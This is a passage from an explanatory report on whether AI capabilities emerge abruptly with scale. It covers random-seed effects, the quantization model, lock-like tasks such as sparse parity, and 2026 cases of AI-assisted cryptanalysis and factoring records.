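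Wu and Lo measured difficulty by how well the smaller models did, which may have produced part of this pattern. If those models were mostly guessing, the "easy" questions would include many where the option they favoured happened to be correct. As models stopped favouring those options, scores would fall on the "easy" questions and rise on the "hard" ones. Wu and Lo also used the two trends to forecast the rise on MMLU from models below the threshold, and did better than a standard S-shaped curve. But they identified the threshold by eye and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the pattern, so this was not a forecast in the ordinary sense.

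### The same model trained hundreds of times

Most studies of scale train each model size only once. Two runs of the same model can turn out differently because its starting parameters and the order of its training data are partly random. A number called the seed determines both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models repeatedly with different seeds.

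In their main experiment, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum starting from the last digit, with hints that helped them line up the columns. The researchers varied either the number of layers or the width of each layer, and trained 200 models at every size. In another experiment, they trained 250 models at every size to count from one number to another, using sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60.

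At many model sizes, the addition results formed two clusters, models that usually succeeded on the longer sums and models that usually failed. A graph with one run per size will therefore jump whenever the next run happens to land in the upper cluster. Zhao and colleagues could make the same task look like a sudden breakthrough or steady progress by plotting different seeds.

This can look like a threshold in scale. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores zero.

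| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 16 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model at each size is more likely to get the sequence in the last column than any other. That sequence makes it look as if the skill requires a model of size 8, although models of every size can learn it. Averaging over two or three runs helps only a little, since the more common outcome will usually dominate. Even an average over many runs can look like a threshold if the chance of success rises quickly with size.

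The addition results were much like this example. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually. The exception was that highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the number of layers went from two to three, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Scale therefore had a real threshold, but at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded.

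These scores counted only exact matches, so the two clusters might have come from strict scoring. To check, the researchers took the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities, and averaged it over all the problems. They used the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over a whole 40-digit answer would hide a single bad digit. The two clusters remained. However, a score based on the worst token is still demanding, and a steep score can separate similar models even if it is continuous.

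Their test on a real language model avoids this problem. They took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers at random and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero while another scored at least 25%, which is the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around or above that level. The clusters in the 10% mixture also appeared in the log-likelihood, a continuous measure, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 seeds had one smooth peak.

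The failed runs had not learned to answer with one of the four options, so this experiment is more about learning a format than gaining knowledge. Learning the format may partly explain why MMLU scores jump in general. It probably doesn't fully explain the threshold Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves the first one. The tests used sentences for which the two rules give different questions. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. When the researchers raised the share of helpful sentences in the training data to 10%, the average score jumped from almost zero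 to about 80%, though some runs still failed completely.

Chance can also produce a U-shaped curve. In the counting experiment, the average score fell and then rose as the researchers widened the network. The successful runs kept improving, and only the share of runs that succeeded dipped. This explanation differs from a distractor, and researchers can't tell the two apart from a single run at each size.

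Repeating these experiments on large models would cost too much, so nobody knows how many of the jumps in the 2022 paper came from chance in a single run. But the experiments do show that an individual model's score can change abruptly, even on a continuous measure, while the odds of success change gradually.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss

As Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out in 2022, the total loss can fall smoothly while performance on single tasks changes abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first. The share of tokens that need the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number,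 so a few skills matter often and a great many matter rarely. If each token needs one skill, the loss after a model has learned n skills is approximately

L_n ≈ a + C × n^−α

where a is the loss on tokens whose skill the model has learned, and C is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law.

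For example, if α = 1, the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. Suppose the loss on a token is 5 if the model lacks the skill needed to predict it, and 1 if the model has that skill.

| Skills learned | Share of tokens needing a missing skill | Average loss | Loss on tokens needing skill 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 | 5 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 1.12 | 5 |
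| 40 | 1.5% | 1.06 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.03 | 1 |

Each time the number of skills doubles, the part of the average loss above 1 falls by about half. Meanwhile, the loss on tokens that need the thirtieth skill stays at 5 and then drops to 1 in a single step. Only about one token in 1,500 needs that skill, so learning it lowers the average loss by less than 0.003, which is too little to notice.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each subtask, the network had to say whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. As networks grew, the average loss followed a power law, but each subtask had a rough scale below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded.

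The evidence from ordinary language is less clear. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a public family of language models. Some tokens improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. This could be because most tokens draw on many skills or because learning is simply gradual, which Michaud and colleagues admit may be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the abrupt drops in loss may be noise. Zhao and colleagues' results make that a serious possibility.

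Studies that follow single models during training also give evidence of hidden jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the total loss into losses on groups of similar examples. They found frequent abrupt improvements that the smooth total had hidden, both in artificial arithmetic and in English text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden shifts in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. One badly chosen metric is unlikely to explain simultaneous shifts in several measures, but these measures describe a model's writing in general, not its success at a task.

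Researchers still use the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from it for models that train repeatedly on the same limited text. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model is good at predicting how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how steeply loss falls with the number of training steps.

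### Which claims are compatible

Many of the claims in this dispute can all be true because they are about different things. Exact match makes GPT-3's progress in arithmetic look more sudden than it was, but the probability of a correct answer on MMLU still has a threshold. Total loss can follow a scaling law while a particular skill appears suddenly. A single model's success can be abrupt even though the chance of success grows steadily with model size.

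Du and colleagues' results on MMLU and C-Eval contradict the stronger claim in Schaeffer and colleagues' preprint, that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities. But a flat exact-match score doesn't show that small models had learned nothing, since their loss on the correct answers may already have been falling.

Neither side's evidence settles whether people can predict these changes. Developers may be able to predict a jump that survives a smoother score if they know the loss at which it happens. A smooth curve may not help them if it measures something other than the ability, as the loss on correct options did.

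## Tasks in which a near miss looks like any other failure

A smoother score is useful only if some failures are better than others and someone can tell which, for example by counting the correct digits in an arithmetic answer. On other tasks every failure produces the same result, so changing the scoring formula cannot reveal progress.

A task is lock-like if the result of a wrong attempt gives no information about how close the attempt was. More precisely, if wrong attempts are grouped by how much of the right answer they contain, every group produces the same result or, if chance plays a part, the same probability of each result. In a conjunctive task, an attempt with nine of ten steps right looks different from an attempt with two right, even though both fail.

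### Locks with and without a click

A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. If the lock gives no sign of progress until it opens, a thief may have to try them all, and will need about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set the wheels one at a time, with at most ten tries each, so the whole lock takes at most 40. A fifth wheel would raise the maximum to 100,000 tries without the clicks, but only to 50 with them.

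Feedback would help the thief even if it didn't show which wheel was right. If a display gave only the number of correct digits, the thief could turn one wheel at a time and watch for the number to change.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave a larger example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it blindly would take about 50 billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Simon argued that people solve hard problems by trial and error, guided by signs of progress on the current problem and by experience of similar ones. Without the clicks, a thief gets no signs of progress but can still use experience, and may open the safe within a few tries by starting with the owner's birthday.

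The simplest formal case is a password check. A program stores one of N possible passwords and answers "yes" to the right guess and "no" to any other. Each "no" rules out only one password. Until the guesser succeeds, every answer is "no" whatever the password is, so the answers can't help in choosing the next guess. No strategy is therefore better than working through a list written in advance. If all passwords are equally likely, the chance of success within t different guesses is t/N. For eight lowercase letters, N is about 209 billion.

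This makes blind search easy to forecast for anyone who knows N. Suppose a guesser has a 0.1% chance of finding the password within a day, and computers double in speed every year. The chance will be about 13% after seven years, 51% after nine and 100% after ten. This rise would surprise someone who had seen only the failures, even though they could have predicted it by dividing t by N. Success on a lock-like task can therefore rise sharply and still be predictable, as long as nobody finds a better method than guessing.

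Some password checks accidentally reveal when a guess is partly right. If the program compares letters one by one and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts with more correct letters. Someone who can measure that difference can find an eight-letter password one letter at a time, in at most 208 tries (26 for each letter). Whether a near miss looks like any other failure therefore depends on everything an observer can measure, including what the designer didn't mean to reveal.

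### Sparse parity

With a password check, you can learn only by guessing. Sparse parity is stranger because the learner has data that identify the answer, but scoring a guess against those data doesn't show how close it is. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses sparse parity to study how neural networks learn.

In sparse parity, each example is a row of n bits, each randomly +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of those bits, always from the same positions. It is −1 if an odd number of the k bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. The learner has to work out the hidden set of positions, S, from examples and their labels.

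An obvious way to test a guess S′ is to multiply the bits at the guessed positions and see how often the product equals the label. The right set always agrees with the label. Every wrong set agrees exactly half the time, because

average of (product over S) × (product over S′) = 1 if S′ = S, and 0 otherwise

Any position that is in both sets appears twice in this expression, and a bit times itself is always 1, so only the positions in exactly one set remain. Their bits are random, so their product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and averages zero. The table shows four guesses when the hidden positions are 4, 17 and 31.

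| Guessed positions | Number right | Bits that remain after cancelling | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 17, 31 | 3 | none | 100% |
| 4, 17, 32 | 2 | 31, 32 | 50% |
| 4, 20, 32 | 1 | 17, 20, 31, 32 | 50% |
| 5, 20, 32 | 0 | all six | 50% |

A guess with k − 1 positions right has exactly zero correlation with the label, as does a guess with none right. On a limited set of examples, a wrong guess might score 46% or 53% by chance, however many of its positions are right.

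With 50 bits and three hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible sets, and 19,599 of them score 50%. But identifying the right one takes very little data. Each label provides at most one bit, and picking one set out of 19,600 takes 14.3 bits, or about 15 examples. A wrong set has an even chance of fitting each new example, so the average number of wrong sets that still fit every example is 0.6 after 15 examples and 0.02 after 20.

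A computer can check 19,600 sets against 20 examples almost instantly. But with k hidden positions among n bits, the number of sets grows roughly as n^k, while the number of examples needed grows roughly as k log n. With ten hidden positions among 1,000 bits, about 78 examples carry enough information to identify the right set, but there are 2.6 × 10²³ sets. Checking a billion sets a second would take about eight million years.

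### Why averages hide the answer

A learner might be able to measure something more useful than how well one set fits. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys a theory that covers a very wide range of such measurements, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this theory, the learner receives only averages over all the data, never individual examples. For each statistical query, it can choose any function of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and it receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ.

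To learn a sparse parity reliably, a learner that makes T queries with tolerance τ needs T/τ² to be at least on the order of n^k, where n is the number of bits and k is the number of bits that determine the parity. If k is 3, doubling n makes this minimum about eight times as large.

No query can test many sets at once. The squares of a query's correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1. If τ is 0.1, at most 100 sets can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with the query, because each of them adds at least 0.01 to that total. If the hidden set is not among those 100, the learner may receive the same answer as it would for random labels. Each such answer rules out at most 100 sets, so the learner needs about 196 queries to get through all 19,600. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation for parities of any size.

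With a tolerance of τ = 0.01, each query could test up to 10,000 sets. But a learner with real data needs about 1/τ² examples to estimate an average to within τ, so it would need about 10,000 examples for each query instead of 100. That is why the bound combines the number of queries with the tolerance.

The same reasoning applies to partial guesses. A learner might design one query to test all 1,176 sets that contain position 4. If the query treats those sets equally, its correlation with each can be at most 0.029, and telling that from zero takes about 1,200 examples. So a partial guess can produce a click, but the click is so faint that detecting it costs about as much as trying the sets one at a time. (Neural networks nevertheless learn small sparse parities, by building up faint correlations of this kind.)

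The theory matters for neural networks because they usually learn from averages too. At each step of training by gradient descent, a computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, averages the results over a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. That average is the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that for random parities, the gradient over all possible inputs is almost the same whichever set is hidden. The part that depends on the hidden set has an average squared size of at most

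G²/2^d

where d is the number of input bits and G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. Their parities could use any number of positions, so there were 2^d of them, about a billion for 30 bits. The result applies to any network design, and a moderately larger network would hardly help. When they trained a simple network on such parities, it did no better than guessing once there were about 30 bits. They point out that the difficulty comes from not knowing the positions, since a suitable network can learn the parity of all the bits.

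The limit doesn't apply to gradient descent if the averages are precise enough to retain traces of single examples, which takes small batches and fine rounding. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) calculates the precision needed. If a computer rounds gradients to multiples of 0.001, gradient descent on batches of fewer than 125 examples can imitate any method that learns from individual examples. With batches much larger than a million, it can do no more than statistical queries can. But the proof uses specially built networks, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find a large parity.

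### What is proved and what is conjectured

The statistical-query bound is proven, but only for learners that work from averages. A learner that sees individual examples can solve the problem quickly by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations.

To set up the equations, write 1 for each bit that is −1, and 0 for each bit that is +1. Every example then shows whether the hidden set contains an odd or even number of the positions marked 1. Suppose there are three positions in all, and three examples give these facts:

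- Positions 1 and 2 include an odd number of hidden ones.
- Positions 2 and 3 include an odd number of hidden ones.
- Positions 1, 2 and 3 include an even number of hidden ones.

The first and third facts differ only by position 3, and one count is odd while the other is even, so position 3 is hidden. The second fact then rules out position 2, and the first shows that position 1 is hidden.

With 50 bits, about 52 random examples are enough on average, and the calculation takes roughly 50³, or 125,000, simple steps. With 1,000 bits, it takes about a billion steps, which would take at most a few seconds on a computer that would have needed eight million years to try every set of ten. The difficulty of parity therefore depends on the method as well as the task. A researcher who knew only how to guess sets could have collected years of failures at 50% accuracy without learning from them that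 a fast method existed.

Gaussian elimination needs about n examples, many more than the minimum. According to Chen, Shu and Zhou's *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024), nobody knows a fast method for finding log n hidden positions that uses far fewer than n examples, even if every label is correct.

The more serious weakness is sensitivity to noise. Gaussian elimination treats every equation as exact, so one wrong label can ruin the solution, and in this respect elimination is itself a conjunctive task. Suppose each label has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that 50 labels are all correct is 8%, so a learner can keep drawing new examples until it gets a clean set. For 1,000 labels, the chance is about 5 in 10²³, which is too low for redrawing to work.

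Gregory Valiant points out in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* that noise makes little difference to how much information the examples contain, but seems to change the computing problem completely. For noisy sparse parity, Chen and colleagues put the best known running time at about (n/k)^(0.8k) when the noise rate is constant, compared with about (n/k)^k for trying every set. With 1,000 bits (n) and ten hidden positions (k), that is about 10¹⁶ steps instead of 10²⁰, ignoring constant factors.

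Most experts believe that no method can do much better, but nobody has proved it. Barak and colleagues trace this conjecture, on which several encryption schemes depend, to a 2003 paper by Michael Alekhnovich. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states it as the claim that the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to k. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists a weaker question as unsolved: whether any polynomial-time method can find noisy parities whose number of hidden positions grows with n, however slowly.

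Other hardness results are conditional. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in which each equation involves only k of the unknowns. It proves that solving this problem takes nearly as long as the known n^O(k) methods take, provided that ordinary noisy parity, with any number of hidden positions, is as hard as people think.

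Such assumptions sometimes fail. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the OpenAI result came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that a refutation also implies faster methods for many other problems, such as finding a network's largest group of points with no links between them. Noisy parity is a different problem from 3-SAT, but the refutation is a reason for caution about any hardness claim based on a long history of failed attempts.

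A proof that one family of methods will fail can also mislead people about other methods. In *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, Bangachev (2026) looked at two standard tools for predicting which problems are hard. In noisy k-XOR, each equation has k unknowns. The usual predictions from both tools are that some cases can't feasibly be solved, but simple algorithms solve them using Gaussian elimination, which the tools don't cover. Bangachev also extended the range of solvable cases by adapting a method from 2009, after AI found the connection.

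### Who lacks the signal

An evaluator with the answer key may easily see partial progress in a failed attempt when the learner or solver has no way to see it. In other cases nobody can see it, because nobody has the key.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained two networks on groups of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The label for each group was the parity of the slopes, so changing any one slope changed the label. The first network learned only from these labels, while the second also learned from the correct slope of each line and so got feedback on every image. The first network was trained for 20,000 steps and the second for 2,500, but the first learned much more slowly, and with larger groups it made no visible progress.

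The task and the final score were the same for both networks. For the network without slope labels, the task was close to a lock, but the researchers had those labels and could have measured at any time how well it recognised slopes. An evaluator with information like this may have some warning even when the final score is flat.

An answer key is less useful if the solver is only guessing. Suppose the combination of a four-wheel lock is 7391 and a thief tries 7392. An evaluator who knows the combination can see that three digits match, but the thief's chance of opening the lock on the next try is 1 in 9,999, the same as if no digits had matched. About one random guess in 280 has exactly three digits right. On the next lock, a thief who made such a guess and a thief who matched no digits will both match 0.4 digits on average.

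Counting matches can even produce a smooth curve that looks like progress. If a program guesses at random at a secret key of 128 binary digits, a typical guess matches 64 of them. The best of ten guesses will match about 73, the best of a thousand about 82 and the best of a million about 91. Someone who extended that trend might expect a complete match after about 10¹⁸ guesses, but the program would need about 10³⁸. The curve measures how many guesses the program has made, and it would look the same for any program that guesses at random.

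Correct digits in a sum are different because they reflect a skill. A model that gets nine in ten digits right on one set of sums will probably do about as well on another set, and better than a model that gets five in ten right. Testing whether scores carry over to new problems of the same kind is a good check on any partial-progress metric, because a score that doesn't carry over measures luck.

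An evaluator can still detect progress on a silent lock by measuring the pass rate. Suppose the thief finds a sheet of 80 random codes, one of which opens the lock. The chance of success on one try rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 80, although wrong guesses still match only 0.4 digits on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator would need about 240 independent trials, each with a new lock and a new sheet, compared with about 30,000 trials without the sheet. A test with 20 trials would probably record no successes in either case.

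If nobody knows the answer to a task, the evaluator sees no more than the solver does. With a forgotten password to an encrypted file, for example, both see only whether a guess opens the file. The evaluator can't count how many characters were correct, and can't run trials on similar files without knowing how the owner chose the password.

### How to classify a real task

Few real tasks are purely lock-like or purely conjunctive. Two questions help to place one:

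1. Can the observer tell a closer failure from a worse one, using everything available, including the answer key, error messages and records of the work?
2. Do solvers whose failures score better also succeed more often on new tasks of the same kind?

If the answer to the first question is no, the task is lock-like for that observer, though another observer may see more. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the partial score measures luck or something irrelevant. If both answers are yes, the observer has a useful measure of partial progress, as in a conjunctive task where each step draws on a skill.

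A mathematical proof passes the first test easily, because a reader can check each step and find the gap. The second test is harder to pass, because a solver can write 50 valid steps that lead nowhere, so the number of valid steps is a poor measure of progress. If a proof is already known, an examiner can give credit for reaching its main intermediate results, but a solver who takes a different route would get none. Simon described the search for a proof as a maze in which people look for signs that they are getting closer. People may misread those signs when the problem is unsolved. If everything depends on one missing idea, the search can be close to lock-like. Once someone has the idea, writing out the proof is a conjunctive task.

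Programmers usually get many signs of how close a program is to working. Passing eight tests out of ten is normally better than passing two, and error messages often show where the problem is. But test results alone can hide that a program is nearly right, since one missing bracket in a thousand lines can make it fail every test. They can also make a program look better than it is, because one that stores the expected answers will pass the tests without solving the problem. An examiner can catch this by running new tests.

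A long travel itinerary is the most clearly conjunctive of the three. Anyone can check each flight, connection and hotel separately, and a planner who gets 18 of 20 bookings right will probably do well on the next trip too. A limit on total cost applies to the whole trip, but an examiner can still measure how far over budget the plan is. The same task becomes a lock for a traveller whose booking site accepts only complete itineraries and shows "not available" for any that fail, though the site's staff can look up which hotel was full.

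## Code-breaking as a test case

Code-breaking is the standard example of an all-or-nothing task, but cryptographers have measured partial progress on methods of attack for decades. Finding such a method is a very different problem from guessing a key, where the message stays secret until someone finds the right key and one that is almost right seems to be worth nothing. If all code-breaking were like guessing keys, no partial-progress metric could show that AI systems were getting better at it.

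### Keys and attacks

Designers of modern ciphers deliberately make a nearly correct key as useless as any other wrong key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, uses keys of at least 128 bits. Decrypting a message with a key that has 127 correct bits produces the same sort of gibberish as using one with 64. A partly correct key is more useful against older ciphers. The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter of a message by an amount that depends on one letter of the key, so someone with five of six key letters right can read five-sixths of the message and work out the rest.

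Cryptanalysts, who look for weaknesses in ciphers, mostly search for attacks rather than guess keys. An attack is a procedure that defeats a cipher with less work than trying every key. Cryptanalysts can measure how good an attack is even if it is too slow to run. If the best known attack takes 2^b operations, the cipher has about b bits of security, and each bit it loses halves the attacker's work. An attack on a 128-bit cipher that takes 2^90 operations is still far too slow to run, but it is about 270 billion times faster than trying every key.

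Researchers also count how many rounds of a cipher an attack can break. A cipher like AES scrambles a message by repeating the same operation, and each repetition is a round. The 128-bit version of AES has ten rounds, and cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximate number of operations needed for the best published attacks on these shorter versions. The last column assumes a computer that does a billion operations a second.

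| Rounds of AES | Operations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 6 | 2^40 | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 2^100 | 40 trillion years |

The sixth round adds 24 bits of security and the seventh adds 60. An attack on six of the ten rounds is therefore far less than 60% of the way to breaking AES, and someone who knew only the first two rows would have badly underestimated the third.

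Measuring an attack's speed in bits can show progress that the number of rounds broken does not. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on seven-round AES that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found almost entirely on its own. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits, but it still breaks only seven rounds. The attacker would need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, so the attack would score zero on any test that requires breaking the cipher in practice.

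### Forecasting the factoring records

RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Each public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Trying primes one at a time would be lock-like, but the number field sieve, the best public method for large numbers, is much faster. The work it needs grows roughly as

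exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The table applies this formula to several sizes of N. It leaves out smaller terms, so the figures for the largest numbers are rough.

| Size of N in bits | Work compared with the 2020 record |
|---|---|
| 829 | 1 |
| 862 | 2.6 |
| 896 | 6.7 |
| 1,024 | 200 |
| 2,048 | 230 billion |

*RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring the 829-bit number RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by a single processor core). Cryptographers use such results to decide how long keys should be. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set the record, said in SciTechDaily that new records must be set regularly to keep key-size recommendations up to date.

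The factoring record stood for six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3, 2026, with the help of the company's Devin agent. On September 19, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). He had found them with Claude.

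Both results were achievable with known methods. In *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, told Hall that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". His estimate is close to the formula's 2.6, and anyone could have made the same estimate in 2020.

The dates were much harder to predict. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists a 232-digit record in December 2009, a 240-digit one in December 2019 and a 250-digit one less than three months later. A cost estimate shows what a well-funded team could factor, but not when a team will decide to try. In 2026 AI agents reduced the human work needed for factoring. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips used for AI. The calculation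 took about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to running about 1,100 GPUs continuously for the ten days it lasted.

A small hint had come in July, when Heinrichs and Januszewski (*cuda-mpqs*) factored a 512-bit number entirely on GPUs. Their result showed that GPUs could do this kind of work, but it gave little indication of what factoring an 896-bit number would require, because they used a different method that suits smaller numbers.

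Better methods can also make keys of every size easier to factor. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found two ways to make attacks on old 1,024-bit keys cheaper. Keys of 2,048 bits, the current minimum, remain secure. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. A thousandfold improvement would still leave a factor of 35 million, so an observer can be confident that 2,048-bit keys will survive gradual improvements to the number field sieve, but not that they would survive a fundamentally better method.

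### HAWK and the missing idea

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. An international team designed it to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this type of cryptography, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Anthropic says the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

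The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would make it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Ivezic reports that they withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk.

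A graph of HAWK-256's security in bits would have shown 64 throughout the review and then 38 after this result, with no warning of the drop. The scale has many values between success and failure, but it measures security only against the best attack anyone has found, so an unfinished idea for a better attack doesn't change it.

Experts did have one clue, because earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain mathematical object would lead to an efficient attack, but those researchers didn't know whether anyone could find it. Even the AI agents disagreed about how close they were. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then made it work.

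The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. In hindsight, that makes it plausible that a model good at combining published techniques would find the attack. But many other schemes also combine well-known mathematics and have not been broken, so nobody could have used this observation to single out HAWK in advance.

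Experts who have seen a new idea can also disagree about how much progress it represents. In November 2026, Anthropic shared results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several NIST standards for resisting quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). One result was a quantum attack that needs computing resources that grow much more slowly than expected as one parameter of the system increases.

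By that measure, the attack was a very large advance. But the standards keep the parameter fixed at 256, where the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Earlier attacks were already impractical, and this one is vastly slower, so it made no progress as measured by the operations needed at real key sizes. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether those improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. Neither measure shows how far the attack is from that point.

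CIRG also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. This would make failures more useful as evidence. If a company reported that a model had made a thousand serious attempts on a cipher without success, outsiders could at least put a rough upper limit on the model's pass rate for that cipher.

### The December 2026 statement

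On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about more serious findings (Anthropic, 2026). Over the previous few months, researchers at the two companies had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had reported them to the US government and moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

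The companies did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods, the exact discovery timelines, or the cost of an attack. The recommended remedy suggests that the weaknesses affect the older public-key systems that the post-quantum standards replace, but the statement doesn't confirm this.

Outsiders had little to base a forecast on. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought AI companies might have undisclosed cryptographic results, but rejected a rumour that one of them had a practical, fundamentally faster way to factor large numbers. In July, Green had called public-key cryptography a promising area for AI because it relies on a few highly structured problems that too few people have studied. This was a good guess about where to look, but Green did not give a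 date or identify a particular system.

Without the discovery dates, outsiders can't tell how much lead time the companies' own tests gave them. They also can't check whether earlier models had come close, or whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If both found the same weakness within a short time, that would suggest that models of that generation could generally find it, rather than that one result was lucky.

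### What the benchmarks measured

Tests of AI code-breaking before 2026 mostly used ciphers that were either very easy or impossible to break. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which models like GPT-4 unscrambled 77% of messages in simple ciphers. Its own test ranged from the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, to RSA and AES. A model can solve a Caesar cipher with a method from any puzzle book. Even the world's best cryptanalysts would fail to decrypt AES without the key, so a model's failure to do so shows nothing about its ability. Few tests used ciphers of intermediate difficulty, which could have shown whether models were approaching research-level work.

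Other tests used security competitions, in which organisers insert a weakness for contestants to find. These are harder, but contestants know that a solution exists. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that language models had gone from failing on "even the most basic ciphers" to finding flaws that experts had missed within one year. The 77% result from 2023 suggests that this description understates the models' earlier ability, unless the company meant basic modern ciphers. Either way, the earlier tests had not predicted the change.

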